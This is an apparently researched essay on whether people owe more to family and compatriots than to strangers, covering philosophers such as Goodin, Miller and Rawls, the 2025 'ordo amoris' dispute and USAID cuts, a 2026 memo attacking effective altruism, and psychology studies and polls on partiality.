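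Mouser (2023), in *Mutual Aid as Effective Altruism*, tries to reconcile mutual aid with effective altruism. Like other defenders of partiality, he thinks favouring his own cousins doesn't mean rating their needs above those of other people's cousins. He also thinks effective altruists are on a "firefighter's treadmill", moving from one measurable rescue to the next without changing the institutions that put people in danger. A trial can show that bed nets reduce malaria, but it is less likely to show whether the nets weakened public pressure for a better government programme. Mutual aid brings together people who can then demand such changes.

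The ride-sharing that sustained the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56 is a good example of what Mouser means, but it was chosen because the boycott succeeded. He doesn't estimate how often local groups produce changes of that size, and he says he isn't claiming that mutual aid is the most effective form of altruism. He makes a reasonable case for putting some effort into it, but he isn't defending community loyalty for its own sake. On his argument, an effective altruist would have much less reason to support a group that never changed anything.

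### Why compatriots might come first

A country is too large for everyone in it to know each other, so defenders of national loyalty need arguments that don't depend on personal ties. Robert Goodin treats special obligations as general duties that society has divided up, and in 1988 he applied this idea to countries. He starts from the fact that governments may do some things to their own citizens that they may not do to foreigners, such as conscripting them into the army. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that compatriots simply count for more.

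Goodin compares countries to hospitals. Every patient matters equally, but patients do better when each has a particular doctor than when every doctor is vaguely responsible for everyone. In the same way, each state takes responsibility for the people in its territory. Goodin prefers this comparison to one with a club, whose members help each other because they all benefit. If a country were like a club, it would owe nothing to citizens too disabled ever to contribute, and a great deal to foreign workers who do.

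This gives governments a reason to look after their own citizens first without treating their lives as worth more. It also limits that priority. If one doctor had a thousand patients and no medicine while another had ten patients and a full cupboard, the hospital would have to reallocate patients or medicine. Goodin accepts that states need a similar reallocation when some have many people to care for and few resources.

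Singer thinks this makes the argument count against national partiality. When he wrote, $1,000 was three times the average yearly income in some countries and would barely keep a family in a rich country for a month. Until governments correct the misallocation, he argues, individuals should use their own money to make up for it. Goodin's argument is about what states should do. It gives Maya a good reason to pay her taxes and expect her government to run decent hospitals, but little reason to donate only within her own country.

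Singer also considers three arguments from the philosopher Christopher Wellman that inequality matters more within a country than between countries. Rich citizens can buy political influence over poorer ones, inequality is worst when it leads to oppressive relationships, and people feel poor by comparison with those around them. Singer gives these points some weight but doubts the last. People in rural Mississippi may not compare their incomes with New Yorkers', he notes, while many Mexicans in Tijuana do compare theirs with incomes across the border. His main reply is that none of this applies to people who lack food and medicine, because they are badly off whoever they compare themselves with.

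Rawls gives more weight to national borders in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagines two countries that are equally rich until one industrialises and the other chooses a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls finds it unacceptable to tax the first country to benefit the second. Singer answers that the same reasoning would forbid taxing a hard-working rich person to help a more relaxed neighbour, though Rawls allows such taxes within a country. Rawls does accept a duty to help poor societies develop decent institutions. Singer objects that this leaves out the people who will die of hunger or preventable disease before those institutions exist.

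### National identity

David Miller, an Oxford political philosopher, thinks arguments like Goodin's start in the wrong place. In *On Nationality* (1995) and later work, he argues that a nation is a community whose members recognise one another, share a history and a public culture, and believe they can act together. He treats national ties much as Scheffler and Kolodny treat friendship. In his view, a relationship creates special duties if it is valuable in itself, couldn't exist in the same form without those duties, and isn't based on injustice. The last condition lets him reject racial loyalty without asking what would produce the most wellbeing.

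Miller holds that everyone has basic rights, which outsiders must respect and sometimes help to secure. But he thinks that citizens owe each other more than this, including a fair share of education and health care, and that their shared identity makes them willing to pay for these services.

Kolodny's account emphasises a history of encounters, which Maya does not have with most of her compatriots. Miller's argument depends on a bond between people who will never meet being valuable in something like the way a friendship is. Shared institutions make this more plausible for compatriots than for people of the same race, since citizens vote together, pay for each other's hospitals and must obey the same laws. But these ties fit Miller's duties best when citizens act through the state. Once Maya has paid her taxes and voted for good schools, it is unclear why her ties to her compatriots should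 also determine which charity she supports.

Miller also argues that universal duties rest on "an implausible account of ethical motivation", because most people's natural sentiments are for those close to them. Singer replies that, outside wars and other emergencies, most people aren't much moved to help compatriots simply because they are compatriots. So if weak motivation excused us from helping foreigners, it would also excuse us from helping most of our fellow citizens. He adds that most people's failure to do something doesn't show that they can't do it or have no duty to.

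His second point is sound, but the first underestimates national feeling. Rich countries typically spend about a fifth of their national income on pensions, health care and other social programmes, and well under 1 per cent on foreign aid. Voters support the social programmes partly because they expect to use them, but they still accept heavy taxes that pay for strangers in their own country and have never accepted anything similar for strangers abroad.

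### Vance and the pope

In late January 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, appealed to the order of love on Fox News while defending the Trump administration's immigration policy. According to Contending Modernities, he said that an American leader's compassion "belongs first to your fellow citizens", but that this didn't mean hating outsiders. He called it a Christian idea that people love their family first, then their neighbour, their community and their fellow citizens, and only after that "can focus and prioritize the rest of the world".

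The former British minister Rory Stewart called this "less Christian and more pagan tribal". Vance told him to google *ordo amoris*, Latin for "order of love". He also asked whether Stewart really thought he had the same duties to a distant stranger as to his own children, according to Evangelicals Now's *JD Vance, Rory Stewart and the order of love*. Hardly anyone thinks so, but the example doesn't help Vance much because it only shows that most people reject the relationship claim in the case of their children. To defend his immigration policy, he needed to show that citizenship gives one stranger a stronger claim than another.

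Some Catholics welcomed Vance's remarks. Word on Fire (2025), a Catholic media organisation, published an essay calling it refreshing to hear a politician use the idea and saying he had expressed it correctly. His list is close to Oderberg's, but his phrase "after that" is ambiguous. It fits the tradition if it means that nearer people usually have stronger claims. If it means that the rest of the world must wait until everyone at home has enough, people abroad may never get help, and a father's minor wants would come before a stranger's life, an ordering Aquinas rejected.

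Pope Francis answered in his *Letter of the Holy Father to the bishops of the United States*, dated 10 February 2025, that Christian love is not "a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people and groups. He said Christians discover the true order of love by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which robbers leave a man half dead, two of his own people walk past him, and a foreigner stops to help.

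The letter was mainly about mass deportations, and in it Francis accepted that a country may regulate migration and protect itself from people who have committed serious crimes. He also wasn't defending the location claim in Singer's sense. The Samaritan ignores nationality, but the wounded man is lying in front of him. In Religion News Service's *Pope Francis takes aim at Vance's definition of 'ordo amoris'* (2025), the theologian Timothy O'Malley explains the neighbour as someone who comes to me face to face and needs help. That definition supports helping a migrant at the door more directly than helping a child with malaria overseas. But Francis also wrote of a fraternity "open to all, without exception" and gave the poorest a special place in it, so he plainly didn't mean to exclude the child.

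### The cuts to foreign aid

The same administration had frozen most foreign aid in January 2025 and later closed USAID, the government's main aid agency. In its reply to Francis, the American bishops' conference prayed for families suffering from "the sudden withdrawal of aid" and asked that the government keep its earlier commitments (USCCB, 2025).

The best-known peer-reviewed estimate of the cuts' effects appeared in *The Lancet* in mid-2025. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues compared death rates across 133 countries and territories that had received different amounts of USAID money. They estimated that the agency's programmes had prevented about 92 million deaths between 2001 and 2021, and projected that continued cuts would lead to more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including about 4.5 million among children under five.

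These figures are much less certain than a count of deaths. Countries that received more aid may have differed in ways the statistical model missed, and the projection depends on how much of the lost aid other donors and governments replace. The range around the central estimate was roughly 8 million to 20 million deaths. Even if the true number were a tenth of the central estimate, the cuts would cause well over a million deaths.

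A ranking that puts citizens first does not by itself justify such cuts, because it doesn't determine how much more a citizen counts. Before 2025 foreign aid took a little over 1 per cent of the federal budget, so Americans already came first by a wide margin. American regulators commonly treat a safety rule as worthwhile if it costs less than about $13 million for each death it prevents. Bed nets save a life for $5,500, so a government that refused to buy them because its citizens count for more would be valuing one citizen at more than 2,000 foreigners. Much aid is far less effective than nets, but even at a tenth of their effectiveness the ratio would be more than 200.

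Supporters of the cuts can say that a government, unlike a private donor, spends money it has taken from its citizens by law and must act for them as a trustee acts for the owners of a fund. This is a better argument than the order of love, and it would justify a strong preference for citizens. But trustees must also respect other people's rights, and Miller himself thinks nations have some duty to secure foreigners' basic rights. The argument also doesn't apply to citizens who choose to send their own money abroad.

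### The memo of September 2026

The accusation that effective altruists put "shrimp over families" came from a memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026. A political adviser to Trump who doesn't work in the White House wrote it, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The memo targeted people who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence, above all Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It described him as one of the builders of the effective altruism network, though he says he isn't a member of the movement.

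The dispute behind the memo was about how fast companies should develop AI. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that several leading figures in the industry had called for a slower pace, while Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. The Defense Department then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". People can reject the movement's views on distance, families and animals and still worry about AI, so the memo's charges would not settle the dispute even if they were all true.

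The first charge is that the movement prefers "foreigners over citizens". This misrepresents the location claim. Effective altruists send money to Malawi because it does more good there, and if lives were cheaper to save in Ohio, they would send it to Ohio. But the charge does point to a real disagreement, because they give citizens no priority when deciding where to donate, and anyone who shares Miller's view may think they should.

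"Shrimp over families" combines two charges: that the movement rejects special duties to family, and that it values animals above people. The Centre for Effective Altruism does not ask anyone to reject those duties, and applies impartiality only to what people set aside for doing good. Some effective altruists do pay for more humane treatment of farmed shrimp. They think that shrimp may be able to suffer and that farmers kill hundreds of billions of them a year, so many small harms might add up to a large one. They don't think one shrimp matters as much as one child. The memo's phrase comes closest to describing a strict consequentialist who accepts both this addition and the maximising claim, and who might therefore have to choose the shrimp over a benefit to her own family.

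The memo's third charge, that effective altruists put "future hypothetical people over the living", is fairer. Strong longtermists count a future person no more than a living one, but because so many people might live later, their calculations often favour helping future people. The charge doesn't apply to the many effective altruists who give to malaria charities, or to those who doubt that anyone can reliably improve the far future.

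The last charge, that the movement prefers "possible machine minds" to Americans, concerns which beings have interests. The claims about location and relationship leave that question open. Someone could believe that a conscious machine's suffering would matter without believing that any machine is conscious now or that machines should come before people. The charge is also a poor fit for the memo's main targets, since Scribner describes the movement's spending on AI safety as meant to keep humans from losing control of AI.

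Singer replied on 20 October 2026 that the movement does not put shrimp over families. He said donors had given $1.4 billion through evaluators such as GiveWell to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, or roughly one life for every $4,100. He contrasted this with the administration's aid cuts, which he said had probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. This figure is lower than the *Lancet* projection because it covers only deaths so far, while the projection runs to 2030.

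His reply corrects the caricature, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks a government owes more to its own people, because that person doesn't dispute the number of foreigners saved. To persuade them, he needs the arguments in his earlier essay. But the $1.4 billion was private money, and Vance's ranking, if read as a matter of stronger and weaker claims, allows an American who has looked after her family and paid her taxes to spend what is left on bed nets.

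## What people judge about favouring family over strangers

Both sides of the debate about special duties appeal to what most people think. Broad and Ross began from common-sense morality, and Vance relied on the belief that a father owes his own children more than a distant stranger. Psychologists have tested how far people hold such beliefs, mostly by describing someone who helps a relative or a stranger and asking participants to judge the helper.

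### A cousin or a stranger

In *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, 2020), the psychologists Ryan McManus, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Liane Young report five studies with 1,399 American adults recruited online. In one of their stories, John notices a woman moving into a flat down the hall and helps her carry her furniture. Some participants read that she was a stranger, and others that she was a cousin John hadn't seen or spoken to in years. In another version, a stranger and the cousin are both moving in and John helps only one of them. The last three studies added a version in which one woman needs help and John stays at home playing video games. Each participant read a different story for each version, so nobody read two versions of John's story.

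In the first study, 209 people rated how good a person the helper was on a scale from 1 to 7. When nobody else needed help, people who helped a stranger were rated 6.27 on average, and people who helped a relative 6.07. When the helper had to choose between the two, the order reversed, with 4.91 for helping the stranger and 5.35 for helping the relative. A second study with 193 people produced the same pattern.

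The penalty for passing over a relative to help a stranger appeared in all five studies and ranged from 0.35 to 0.64 standard deviations. At the lower end, a random rating of the helper who chose his relative would be higher than a random rating of the one who chose the stranger about 60 per cent of the time. The extra credit for helping a stranger was small in the first two studies, at 0.17 and 0.25 standard deviations. It was no longer significant in everyday stories in the next three, though a small effect remained when the researchers pooled all five.

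Participants thought less of the man who passed over his cousin, but they didn't think he was bad. His average rating stayed above the midpoint whenever the scale ran from bad to good, and he scored about one standard deviation higher than a man who ignored his cousin for a video game. The participants' lower opinion of him still conflicts with Singer's view that a cousin who has been out of touch for decades has no better claim to help than any other acquaintance.

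McManus attributes the pattern to people's belief that they owe relatives more help than they owe strangers. On this account, helping a stranger earns more credit because it goes further beyond duty, and ignoring a relative loses more credit because it breaks a stronger duty. In the fourth study, 305 participants rated, from 1 to 9, whether the helper had violated or fulfilled an obligation. Helpers who chose the stranger scored 5.20, close to the midpoint, and those who chose the relative scored 6.27. These ratings helped predict moral judgements even after the researchers allowed for what participants thought people usually do.

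The fifth study, with 388 people, tested whether people always think family should come first. Half the participants read everyday stories like John's. The others read about people whose jobs require fairness, such as Debbie, a professor. Two students, one of them her cousin's daughter, ask to meet her to discuss graduate school, and she replies to only one. The table gives the average ratings of moral goodness on a scale from 1 to 7.

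| Setting | What the person did | Stranger | Relative | Gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | Helped the only one in need | 6.22 | 6.05 | 0.14, not significant |
| Everyday life | Helped this one instead of the other | 4.56 | 5.33 | 0.64 |
| Everyday life | Refused the only one in need | 3.81 | 3.34 | 0.39 |
| Job requiring fairness | Helped the only one in need | 6.05 | 5.75 | 0.24 |
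| Job requiring fairness | Helped this one instead of the other | 4.65 | 4.30 | 0.28 |
| Job requiring fairness | Refused the only one in need | 3.32 | 3.33 | 0.01, not significant |

Participants thought better of Debbie when she chose the student she didn't know, and thought this choice better fulfilled her obligations. The same people might admire Maya for helping her nephew with a school bill but distrust her if, as trustee of a charity, she gave a grant to his school.

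### Blood and closeness

In *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations*, McManus, Mason and Young (2021) themselves point out two weaknesses in the obligation ratings. First, it is unclear what it means to fulfil an obligation "somewhat". Second, participants answered after learning what the helper had done, so their opinion of him may have influenced their view of his duty. In two new experiments with 1,310 people, the researchers asked how strong the obligation was before revealing whom the person helped.

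Participants thought people owed more to a sibling than to a cousin, and more to a cousin than to a stranger. They again gave more credit for helping a stranger than for helping a relative when the helper didn't have to choose between the two. They thought less of someone who helped a stranger instead of a relative, and less of someone who helped a cousin instead of a sibling.

The experiments only partly supported the explanation that people give more credit for helping a stranger because the duty to do so is weaker. On that explanation, participants who saw the biggest difference between the duties to relatives and to strangers should have given the most extra credit, but they didn't. Participants' views of these duties predicted how differently they judged the helpers only when the helper had to choose between two people.

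The second experiment also described some relatives as estranged and others as friendly, and recorded how close participants assumed the two people were and how often they assumed the two had helped each other. Participants' judgements of obligation matched these assumptions more closely than they matched genetic relatedness. This fits Kolodny's view that a history of mutual care creates special duties. It doesn't fully explain why people favoured cousins who hadn't spoken for years, unless they assumed that any two cousins share some history.

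### Friends, spouses and presidents

John gives no reason for helping the stranger. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) studied how people judge someone who puts strangers first on principle. Their four studies had 2,086 participants in total. In the first, 192 people read one of two stories. Janet, an engineer, must choose between cheering up her lonely mother at the weekend and rebuilding houses for families who lost theirs in a flood. Susan, who has won $2,000, must choose between paying to fix her grandson's car and giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation. Each woman said she made her choice either to bring greater happiness to more people or because of her duties to her family.

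Most participants thought the woman should help her relative. Across the studies, people preferred the partial woman as a friend or spouse, but not as a political leader. In the first study they rated the impartial woman as the better prospective president, though the difference was statistically significant only in Susan's story. The researchers adjusted for how wrong each participant thought the impartial choice was, so the preference for the partial woman doesn't just reflect disagreement with that choice. People may want a friend who will help them even when somebody else needs help more, but a president who won't favour her own friends.

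Everett and colleagues also studied people who would harm one person to save many, which strict consequentialism can require too. Participants reacted much more strongly to these people. They considered those who refused to do this more moral and trustworthy, preferred them in a range of roles, and entrusted them with more money in economic games.

The researchers measured participants' own leanings with the *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, nine statements that people agree or disagree with. Five measure *impartial beneficence*, the belief that we should do the most good for everyone equally, even when this requires great personal sacrifice. One of these is that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save somebody's life. The other four measure acceptance of *instrumental harm*, for example by asking whether it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help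 several others.

Among the general public, impartial beneficence and acceptance of instrumental harm are only weakly related. When Guy Kahane and colleagues introduced the scale in 2018, they found that people who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to have more empathy, while those who accepted instrumental harm tended to have less. The two attitudes were closely linked only in a sample of moral philosophers. So if someone gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities, that is usually not good evidence that she would also break rules for the greater good, though it would be better evidence if she were a moral philosopher.

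In 2021, Kyle Law, Dylan Campbell and Brendan Gaesser published four studies of a trade-off that effective altruists face, in which someone uses resources to help a larger number of socially distant people, such as foreigners, instead of a smaller number of people close to them. Participants found helping distant people less acceptable when it meant not helping someone close. They also expected people who made that choice to have worse relationships, and cooperated less with them. In the fourth study, social distance mattered even though everyone in need was equally far away physically. This fits Nagel and Waldmann's finding that physical distance does not by itself affect how strong people think the duty to help is.

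In two large British studies, *Impartial Beneficence Trade-Offs* (Ragelis, 2026) found that people who believe in impartial beneficence were more willing than others to help a stranger instead of a friend when the stranger's need was greater. This doesn't show that most people would choose the stranger. The finding counts against the idea that people only profess impartial concern, but the studies measured willingness, not what people did when a real friend asked for help.

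### Outside the English-speaking world

All participants in the 2020 studies lived in the United States, and Americans may be unusually ready to admire help for strangers. McManus suggests that in some other societies, people might see such help as a misuse of scarce resources. They might then punish a man like John more for passing over his cousin and be more forgiving of a professor like Debbie who favours a relative.

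A 1992 study by the psychologists Joan Miller and David Bersoff had a similar result. They asked Americans and Indians about conflicts between justice and duties to particular people. In one story, a man can get the rings to his best friend's wedding on time only by stealing a train ticket. Indians were much more likely than Americans to put the friend first.

Approval of helping relatives seems close to universal. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperation, including helping kin, and found that people regarded them as good in 961 of 962 cases. But a society can approve of helping family without thinking that family comes first, and the records don't measure how people weigh relatives against strangers.

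In a 2022 paper, Julia Marshall, Paul Bloom and colleagues asked 1,140 children and adults from five societies who is obliged to help others. Older children and adults generally thought that parents had a stronger obligation than friends, and friends a stronger one than strangers, though the differences were larger in some societies than in others. Younger children, from about age five, tended to say that everyone was obliged to help, including strangers. These findings suggest that people learn some of their partiality as they grow up, and that how much they learn depends partly on where they live.

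### Polls on effective altruism

When Singer defended effective altruism in October 2026, he cited a report in *The Economist* that most people familiar with its tenets support it. He gave neither the percentage nor the wording of the question. Both matter, and so does how the survey decided who was familiar with the movement, because very few people know what it is.

The polling company YouGov reported that 22 per cent of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, a post on the movement's forum, calls this very unlikely. In an earlier survey of 6,130 people, 19 per cent said they had heard of effective altruism, but only about 2.6 per cent passed the strictest checks.

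Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Twelve per cent claimed to know the term "effective altruism", but 8 per cent claimed to know "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. After asking people to explain effective altruism in their own words, the researchers estimated that only 1 to 2 per cent had heard of it.

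Between 65 and 70 per cent of those people viewed the movement positively, and between 20 and 28 per cent viewed it negatively. These figures support Singer's claim, but they come from perhaps a hundred respondents at most. *Pulse 2024*, the previous year's survey, shows how unstable such figures are. Of the people who passed its looser test of awareness, 70 per cent were positive and 22 per cent negative, compared with 51 and 38 per cent of those who passed the stricter test. Both surveys predate the press attention of September 2026, which must have introduced many more people to the movement, often through its critics.

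The 2025 survey also described effective altruism to everyone who hadn't heard of it. According to the description, effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to "find the most effective ways of doing good", for example by comparing how much charities achieve per dollar, and mostly support work on global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as artificial intelligence. After reading it, 57 per cent were positive, 36 per cent neutral and 7 per cent negative. Democrats were more favourable than Republicans, by 67 per cent to 50 per cent.

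Nothing in that description suggests that anyone loses out when effective altruists give. Respondents judged the movement much as participants judged John when only a stranger needed help. The White House memo's phrase "shrimp over families" presents the movement as a choice against one's own family, and people who help strangers are rated lower when they make that choice. McManus advises people who promote impartial giving to talk about the good it does for strangers without drawing attention to what their own families might lose. That is probably sound advice for a fundraising letter, but it gives a supporter no answer to a critic who brings up the family.

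### Whether intuitions are evidence

Suppose that nearly everyone, everywhere, thinks people owe more to their relatives. Singer denies that this is evidence that they do, because evolution could have produced the belief whether or not it is true. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection tends to favour a gene for helping a relative when

rB > C

Here C is how much helping lowers the helper's chances of reproducing, B is how much it raises the relative's, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of 1/2 and first cousins an r of 1/8, so natural selection favours a sacrifice if a sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses, or a cousin more than eight times. This predicts the order of siblings, cousins and strangers that participants gave in the 2021 experiments. Everett and colleagues suggest another explanation for non-consequentialist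 intuitions. If people prefer partners who keep their commitments, individuals with such intuitions will have found more partners and left more descendants.

In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer used an evolutionary argument against the feeling that it is worse to push a man off a footbridge to save five people than to divert a trolley into him. In his view, we recoil from violence at close range because our ancestors could hurt each other only that way. He thinks it can't matter morally that one way of killing has been possible for a million years and the other for only a few centuries. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene compares moral feelings to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in ordinary conditions and badly in unusual ones. Evolution, culture and experience have prepared us for familiar problems, but saving a child on another continent is an unfamiliar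 one, because our ancestors couldn't do it.

Greene's comparison casts doubt on some partial feelings more than others. Caring for one's own child is one of the most familiar problems people face, so by his test the feeling that Maya should look after her daughter may be fairly reliable, but her lack of feeling for a child in Malawi is not. The test is less helpful when she has to choose between the two children, because that choice is new.

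Critics reply that the argument undermines impartial intuitions as well. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in response in 2012 that Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence survives because evolution would never have favoured caring as much about strangers as about oneself, so those who accept the axiom must have reached it by reason.

Kahane replied in 2014 that the evolutionary argument against special duties also threatens impartial benevolence. Impartial benevolence gives nobody a reason to help unless suffering is bad, and the belief that suffering is bad is easy to explain by evolution, since animals that didn't mind injury died young. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, it discredits this one too, and impartial benevolence no longer gives anyone a reason to help. If this belief can survive its origin, perhaps the belief in special duties can too. Singer's side can reply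 that we know pain is bad by feeling it, not by intuition. But a person who feels her own pain learns only that it is bad for her. She needs a further step to conclude that she should care equally about everyone's pain, and people disagree about that step.

Impartial intuitions may also have origins unrelated to whether they are true. In 2019 Jonathan Schulz and colleagues found that people trusted strangers more, and were more willing to treat them fairly, in regions that the medieval Western Church had influenced for longer. They argued that the Church broke up large networks of kin by forbidding marriages between cousins, so people had to learn to deal with outsiders. If this is right, some of the appeal of impartiality comes from medieval marriage law, and a critic who dismisses family loyalty because of its origins must apply the same argument to impartiality.

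The philosopher Selim Berker made a more general objection in 2009. Science can show that a feeling responds to closeness or kinship, but not that these are morally irrelevant. The judgement that they are irrelevant is itself an intuition. Singer's case against racial loyalty rests on the harm it has done, and would be just as strong if nobody knew how such loyalty arose.

The argument from evolution, like Broad's account of competing societies, weakens only the defence of special duties that relies on how many people believe in them. It does not weaken defences based on the value of friendship or on what a child can expect of her parents.

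### What impartial conduct costs in trust

Even if the ratings don't show what people owe each other, they are useful to both sides, because trust matters on any view. In the 2020 studies, choosing a stranger over a relative lowered ratings of trustworthiness by 0.43 to 0.83 standard deviations, more than it lowered ratings of moral goodness. On the two-level view, this lost trust is a harm like any other, so Maya has an impartial reason to be someone her relatives can rely on. A defender of special duties will say that people trust her less when she chooses a stranger because she has let a relative down.

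Most participants knew only one or two facts about an invented person. Maya's friends have known her for years, so one surprising donation would probably change their opinion of her much less. But the relatives in the 2020 stories were distant, and passing over a sister would presumably reduce trust more than passing over a cousin.

When Maya gives a tenth of her salary to buy bed nets and nobody close to her goes without, she is like John when only a stranger needs help. The studies suggest she would lose no trust and might gain a little. She would lose some if her cousin asked for $5,500 for an operation and she sent the money to the Against Malaria Foundation instead. A strict consequentialist who compared needs afresh each time would lose trust this way repeatedly.
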